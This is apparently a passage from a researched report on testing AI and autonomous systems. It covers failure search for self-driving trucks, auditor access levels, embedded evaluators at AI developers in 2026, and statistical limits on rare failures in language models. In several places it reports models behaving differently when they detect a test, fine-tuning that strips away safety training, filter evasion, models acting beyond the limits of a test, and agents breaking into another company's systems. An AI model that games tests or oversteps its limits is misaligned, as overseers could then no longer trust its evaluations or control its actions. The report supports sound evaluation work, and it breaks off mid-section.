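Until recently, researchers had tried these search methods almost entirely on simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The search algorithms added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, funded the work and employs three of the researchers.

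Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous of its own samples, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. A simple driving model crashed in 40% of its random runs, so a method's success on such models is weak evidence that it will work on commercial software.

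The diffusion method found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing but may have been more useful. Adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on a single pattern of errors, a problem called mode collapse, and its patterns were much less probable than those from the diffusion method. Of the diffusion method's nine collisions, avoiding four would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could. The other five pointed to faults in the planning software.

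The estimated probability of these collisions depends on the model of sensor error. Warner and colleagues assumed a limit on the sensor's accuracy rather than measuring a real sensor. In their model, errors grow with distance and are equally likely to fall to the left or right. If successive errors in such a model are independent, twenty in a row will all fall to the left about once in a million times. But a sensor knocked out of alignment could produce errors to the left for the rest of the trip. The collisions found by adaptive stress testing depended on errors to the left, so the model may assign an extremely low probability to a failure that a loose bracket would make common.

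### How well simulated failures carry over

A simulator that is harsher than reality produces failures that would never happen in real driving, but engineers can often catch these by trying to recreate them on a test track. If the simulator is too gentle, it hides real failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the differences between simulated and real driving, calls the result "false confidence".

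*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching tests of a small model car and its digital copy under four set-ups: full simulation, the real car with simulated sensor data, the real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data, and the real car with real obstacles. Full simulation understated how much real driving varies. Using the real car with simulated sensor data made its movements realistic, but the sensor data was still too clean, and errors in sensing changed the car's behaviour more than errors in movement did. Of the three artificial set-ups, only the one with virtual obstacles in real sensor data reproduced the real failures. This is a good reason to keep real sensors in a test, although an experiment with a model car avoiding stationary obstacles indoors can't show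 how large the gap between simulation and reality is for a truck on a highway.

How realistic a simulator must be depends on what it is for. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving-system testing at several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator may be good enough to test planning but unsuitable for testing perception. The truck study, for example, altered the reported position of a vehicle the truck had already detected, so it could find faults in the planning but not a case in which the cameras missed the vehicle altogether.

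Searches also can't find failures that depend on disturbances the simulation leaves out. The ACAS X study simulated noise-free sensors and pilots who always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay. The search could not find failures involving a pilot who obeyed an air traffic controller instead, however long it ran. Omissions can also make a system look worse than it is. The simulator did not model the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft, so it overstated how often pilots would make such manoeuvres.

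### When a search finds nothing

The ACAS X search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether those encounters were safe or the algorithm missed the failure. At least some searches that find nothing have missed a failure, since the algorithm found more failures when it had more computing time. The results also depend on the algorithm's settings. In the truck study, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96% of runs at the usual learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm changes after each update. The figure was 3% both at roughly three times that rate and at a sixth of it. A tester who tried only one of those two rates might have concluded that the truck was nearly safe.

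If a tester draws runs at random from real conditions and sees no failures, the result puts an upper limit on the failure probability. A search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because the algorithm does not choose runs at random. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a set of runs covers the possible disturbances, such as the size of the largest region with no run in it. These measures become hard to use when there are many variables. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, eight surrounding cars could each make one of 33 moves every tenth of a second, giving about 1.4 trillion combinations per time step.

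*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimate with an error bound that holds for a limited number of runs. Even a valid bound covers only the disturbances included in the model. An easier check is to run the search first on a version of the system with a known fault. If the algorithm can't find that fault, then finding nothing in the new version is only weak evidence that the new version is safe.

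## What white-box access adds to a test

The algorithms that searched for failures in aircraft and trucks received only the outcome of each run. A tester who can see inside the system has more information to guide the search, and can run some tests that are impossible with only inputs and outputs. This now matters in practice for large language models, because in 2026 developers began inviting outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

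### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access that an auditor might have. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the values its neurons take for a given input), its gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). De facto white-box access lets the auditor run the same analyses but not copy the weights, for instance because everything runs on the developer's servers.

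Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor may have all of these without ever querying the model, or have the weights without knowing anything about the training data.

The table condenses Casper and colleagues' list of techniques. Grey-box access varies a lot, and the grey-box column covers the case where the auditor sees only output probabilities.

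| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
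| Review of data, methods and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

### What the inside offers

A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a black-box tester who varied them one at a time would need about that many queries to estimate the gradient at a single image. A tester with the weights can calculate the whole gradient with roughly the computation of a few queries. More sophisticated black-box methods need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate.

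The advantage is smaller for language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods, including writing prompts by hand, compete well on these models. But gradient-based searches find different failures, such as those triggered by apparent gibberish that a person would never think to try. Black-box auditors can get part of this benefit by searching for attacks on an open model and trying them on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. If none of the attacks transfers, though, the reason may be that the two models are too different.

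Fine-tuning can reveal dormant abilities. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability to answer them may remain. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, because users can then fine-tune the model themselves. For a model behind a well-guarded interface, the result is closer to a worst case. The auditor also has to check that the examples didn't simply teach the model a new ability, for instance by testing it on tasks they left out.

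Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal values, or activations, represent and how they lead to its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference in 1,000 conversations doesn't rule one out in the next. An auditor who can read the activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do this, the model would lack the information it needs to pander. But the auditor knows only that the classifiers they tried have failed. Even a successful classifier doesn't show that the model panders, because the model may represent the user's politics without using that information.

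Access to separate components lets an auditor see which part of a product keeps it safe. Suppose one model writes dangerous answers to 20% of hostile prompts and a filter stops 95% of them, while another model writes dangerous answers to 1% and has no filter. Both products give dangerous answers to 1% of hostile prompts. If someone finds a phrasing the filter doesn't recognise, the first product's rate jumps to 20% and the second's stays at 1%. This test doesn't require the weights, because the developer can offer a version without filters through an ordinary interface. OpenAI (2026) confirms that some outside tests of its models' hacking skills use lowered safeguards to measure the underlying capability. The same disclosure describes incidents at two testing partners in which models acted beyond the intended limits of the test, so a tester who removes the safeguards needs a more secure place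 to run the model.

Documents and data can reveal problems that no query would. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. The scores from Epic's sepsis model showed that it did worse than Epic claimed, but explaining much of the gap required knowing how Epic had defined sepsis. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed a section of a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed its use of AI for research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, flaws that testing the model would not have revealed.

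### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code and only the numbers differ. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold *t* on at least one input in the test set:

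neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* on some test input) / (all neurons).

If a network has 1,000 neurons and the test set pushes 620 of them over the threshold at least once, coverage is 62%. Raising the threshold lowers the figure for the same tests.

Low coverage may mean that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is weak evidence that they are thorough. If one neuron in the pedestrian detector responds to darkness and another to rain, a dark, dry image and a bright, rainy one cover both neurons but miss the failure that occurs only when it is both dark and raining. Covering pairs of neurons would help, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the output was right, so a tester still needs an oracle.

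Experiments give little reason to expect that raising neuron coverage will find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified algorithms that generate test inputs to also activate more neurons. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and predictions skewed towards particular classes. One reason may be that an algorithm can activate more neurons by producing images unlike anything a camera would record. A tester could reasonably use coverage to look for neglected inputs, but a developer who made 95% coverage a condition of release would be relying on a number with no established link to safety.

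### Whether black-box audits are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and they may miss hidden triggers and other unusual failures. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A list of bad outputs also does little to help engineers find the cause.

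This argument is strongest when an attacker may be looking for the failure, or when the auditor has to rule out something rare. It is weaker for measuring ordinary performance. The Michigan researchers needed no gradients to find that Epic's model missed two-thirds of septic stays. Casper and colleagues are right that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, but a tester who samples from real use and assumes that conditions will stay the same can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. White-box methods also rest on assumptions, and Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis of large networks is still unsolved.

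The paper draws on many separate studies and has no experiment in which auditors with different levels of access examine the same system, so the size of the advantage from white-box access is unclear. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour and has an interest in wider access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that outputs are definite evidence about a system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Black-box tests also work for any architecture, protect trade secrets, cost less than the alternatives and can include hypothetical cases.

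The first of these arguments holds only if the auditor tests the same version, with the same settings and filters, that the public will use. Even then, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Some models behave worse in tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Reading a model's reasoning can only partly help an auditor spot metagaming, because models often don't mention hints they have used, according to evidence cited by Konrad and colleagues.

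A better argument for black-box tests is that they don't depend on a model's architecture. A hospital can run the same test on two companies' sepsis models, or on the old and new versions of one, while an interpretability method may need rebuilding for each. Cen and Alur add that large-scale auditing can't be tailored to every system. This is a good reason to rely mainly on black-box tests for the many hiring tools that New York City requires employers to have audited each year. The argument is much weaker for the few most capable language models, because a mistake could affect far more people and a tailored audit is affordable.

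Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law allows a failure rate of 2%, and an auditor finds 3 failures in 200 randomly chosen cases, or 1.5%. If the law presumes the system is safe, this result gives no reason to reject that presumption. If the law presumes the system is unsafe, the developer hasn't proved otherwise, because a system that fails exactly 2% of the time would produce 3 or fewer failures in about 43% of such samples. Someone therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof before the auditor can work out how much evidence, and so how much access, the audit needs.

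Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Both arguments support more access for some audits, but the two groups disagree about how often an auditor should need it.

Konrad and colleagues object to the idea that regulators should refuse to authorise a system until someone can explain how it works inside. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on their exams, supervised practice and past results, without a theory of what happens in their brains. Konrad and colleagues would likewise have regulators authorise an AI system for a particular use if it met six conditions: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 or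 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so good interpretability results can't make up for a lack of monitoring.

The comparison with surgeons is limited because examiners have long experience of how human skill carries over from one operation to the next, while a model can do well on one task and fail on another that looks almost the same. Konrad and colleagues use this unevenness to argue for authorising each use separately, which seems right, but the unevenness also makes past results a less reliable guide. They don't include an acceptable failure rate in their six conditions, and they treat a full score as permission to consider deployment, not as a reason to go ahead.

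They also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal values and getting its output to reflect them. The result supports their view that understanding a model doesn't make it safe. But it also supports examining the model's internals, because an engineer could not tell from the answers alone whether the model had failed to detect the hazard or had detected it and left it out. Both papers can be right, since Casper and colleagues want interpretability as evidence and don't make it a condition of deployment.

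### What outside evaluators received in 2026

In early 2024, as far as Casper and colleagues knew, outside auditors of leading proprietary models were getting black-box access and a few documents. By June 2026, METR (2026) had received more than this for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It got the final model, a second version described as "railfree", and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI provided these through an interface, and its legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control over the report.

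Access didn't widen everywhere. Citing the Financial Times, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the British government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Giving evaluators more files is of limited use if they don't have time to read them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

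In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. They are usually called embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper that Casper co-wrote, recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It says the assessments should cover how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, what limits it places on them, and whether its models act as their developers intend (alignment).

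Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise by starting to give a METR team employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the details. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings. Because METR can't see the architecture, it probably lacks full white-box access, so the main gain is outside-the-box access to internal records and to staff who can explain them.

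Other evaluators have less access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against having other significant business with the companies they assess.

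Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR five days after Anthropic's announcement, but they worked under the older terms. They used only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their review is therefore not evidence of what the new access can uncover.

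OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals during training. Its work is the closest to a white-box audit, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" is its own researchers.

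This is more than outsiders had before, but it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

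The terms also limit what the public can learn. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only about released models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, that committee can act on it, but the public will not be able to tell whether it did.

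## What a passed test proves about rare failures

When a system passes every test in a random sample of real use, testers can put an upper limit on the probability that it fails on any given use. The limit falls slowly as they run more tests, so they can often rule out common failures but may never be able to rule out the rarest ones.

### The 3/*p* rule

The calculation that gave 149 runs for a single prompt also works for a random sample of different demands. If a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this is 5% or less, a tester who saw no failures can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The number of passes this takes is

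(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For *p* = 0.001, the exact number of passes needed is 2,995 at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

After 2,995 passes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in a thousand uses. But a system that fails at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a million uses, the tester would need about 3 million passes. In general, to show that a system will fail at most once, on average, over some amount of future use, a developer has to test it on about three times that much use.

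A safe system can easily fail such a test. A system that fails once in 2,000 demands fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure. A system that fails a tenth as often as allowed has a 74% chance. After a single failure, the tester needs about 4,740 demands in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

The 95% is also easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems never fail, and the other 990 fail slightly more than once in a thousand demands. After 2,995 demands each, all 10 good systems and about 49 of the bad ones would pass, so most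 of the systems that passed would be bad.

### Cars and aircraft

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The figures here come from *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Showing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles.

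Less severe events are easier to test for because they are more common. The US recorded about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the claim that a car's injury rate is no higher than that. But a low injury rate doesn't show that the fatality rate is low, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a few deadly situations badly. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence came in.

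Two papers from 1993 had already made a similar argument about software for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and that one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

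Fixing faults as testing finds them usually lowers a program's failure rate, but reaching the rate a high-stakes system needs can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. An aircraft control program that handles ten inputs per second would need a failure probability of about 3 in a million billion per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

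Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that rarely receive input and can be tested quickly. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. An AI function needs more than fast execution to qualify. A hospital could rerun thousands of old cases in an hour, but it can't produce millions of new, realistic cases on demand. A tester must also judge each output, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

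In the other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other kinds of evidence could make up for the limits of testing, including models of how a system's parts fail together and records of good engineering practice. They found that combining evidence could support stronger claims than testing alone, but not strong enough to meet the most demanding requirements. The difficulty, as Strigini and two colleagues later put it, is that a system can be worse than required and still be good enough to pass any practical amount of testing.

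Regulators have dealt with this in different ways, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). US and European aviation rules require that catastrophic failures occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. But for software design faults, regulators accept evidence that the developer followed good practices instead of statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Statistical testing is more practical for a nuclear plant than for an aircraft because the plant has several layers of protection, so a single system usually doesn't have to meet such an extreme requirement.

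The aviation approach is harder to apply to an AI function. When there is no formal specification to review the function against, a record of good practice is weaker evidence of how the function will behave.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/*p* rule depends on four assumptions, and a test report seldom gives enough information to check them all.

The demands must be independent. Suppose a tester creates 3,000 prompts by wording each of 300 questions ten ways. If all ten versions of a question always pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 300 tests, and the limit is 1%, ten times higher than it appears. Miles driven on the same few roads have the same problem.

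The system must stay unchanged for earlier test results to apply to it. Developers of driverless cars keep updating the software, and a fatal crash would probably lead to a redesign, which could make the earlier miles irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a fair approximation if a simple, unchanging safety system catches most of the learned part's errors. They also warn that updating the learned part changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

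The limit holds only if the tests represent the operational profile. If the tests left out a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real use, the limit from 2,995 passes covers only the other 99%. The system might fail on every demand of the missing kind, so its overall failure probability could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the apparent limit of 0.1%. The same thing can happen if the system's use changes after the test (distribution shift).

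Finally, the grader must recognise failures. A grader that catches only half of them doubles the limit from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a test found no failures, the tester cannot tell from the results whether the grader missed any.

Passing more tests doesn't correct any of these problems. A million passed tests that left out a group of the hospital's patients would give a very low upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would still be wrong for the hospital.

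### Starting from what is already known

The calculation for driverless cars considers only the miles driven. A researcher who worked on an alternative argues in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this is unrealistic, because nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and those precautions justify some confidence before it reaches the road.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier confidence with new evidence. The assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities after the test. When the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who picks a prior for mathematical convenience may get a reassuring answer that comes mostly from that choice.

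Conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of this danger. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of at most ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles. The assessor needs to show only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate of at most *p* = 1.09 per 100 million miles.

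With no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10% just above *p*. The good car is then no better than the assessor's belief requires, and the bad car is barely worse than a human driver, so it takes as many miles as possible to tell them apart. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. Each mile without a fatality multiplies them by about e^(*p* − ε), and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The number of miles is therefore

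*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − ε) ≈ 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million.

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. The same formula shows how much depends on the starting belief:

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row follows from the method, since an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no more evidence. An assessor who starts out 90% sure also gets most of their final confidence from before the road test.

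After a single fatality, the least favourable prior would instead put the 90% at the lowest fatality rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one in a million billion miles. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so its occurrence would be very strong evidence against the car being that safe. By their formula, the developer would need about 1.6 billion miles to reach 95% confidence, compared with about 435 million by the method in the RAND study. No amount of driving, with or without fatalities, could support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor's stated belief gives no reason to trust any lower rate.

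The argument therefore depends on whether anyone could justify the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would base the initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults, and strengthen it with simulation. But for a new kind of driverless car, there may be few similar systems to count. Bishop and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, also point out that dangerous situations can be hard to detect, and that nobody can measure how well a safety system works separately from the car it protects, because a system that stops one car in time may fail in another that makes different mistakes.

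The method is more convincing when the requirement is modest. Suppose an inspection robot must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor has good reason to be 90% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000. The robot would then need about 830 passes instead of 2,995, and engineers could reasonably base that 90% confidence on similar robots. Bishop and colleagues also make extreme requirements more manageable by asking only whether the system will avoid a mishap over a limited period of future use.

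### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can fail far more often than a car because it handles so many requests. If one prompt in 100 million leads to a dangerous answer, a test of a million prompts will probably find no dangerous answers, but 10 billion prompts in real use will produce about a hundred. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

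*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tries to get more information from each passed test. It measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. Two queries may both get a safe answer, but one with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 is much closer to a failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

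Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give evidence that many requests that get a safe answer on one try can get a harmful one on another. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that graded the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless.

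The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability *P* to a score, −ln(−ln *P*), which spreads out the differences between small probabilities. A higher score means a higher risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
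4. Extend the line to the share that matches the planned use. For 100,000 queries, this is 1 in 100,000.

The straight line is an assumption. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, which predicts such a line for many common distributions once the scores are high enough. If *Q* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line, then

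log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, so *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.53. A line through these points has *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −11.98. For *n* = 100,000, the formula gives a score of −0.14, which converts to a probability of 32%. So a developer who had tested 1,000 queries and found none with more than about a 1% chance of a bad answer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one about a third of the time.

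The solution printed in the paper has −*b* where it should have +*b*. In this example, the wrong sign would change the forecast from 32% to 99.9%. It is probably only a misprint, since such large errors would have been obvious in the results, and a later paper by other researchers gives the correct formula.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological subjects, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, including the many low ones, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability.

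| | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one bad answer, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the errors in forecasts made from 1,000 queries. The chance of at least one bad answer matters because small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

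The tail method did better, and its lower share of underestimates is particularly useful because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But its average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Larger test sets reduced the average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries, from 2.2 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

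Most of these results concern the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this quickly from the model's word probabilities, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and the method was right 75% of the time when predicting whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but finding a keyword doesn't show that an answer would help anyone.

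The models were Claude 3 Haiku, versions of Claude 3.5, and two base models without the final training. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, so the error rates may not apply to its current ones.

### Why the line can mislead

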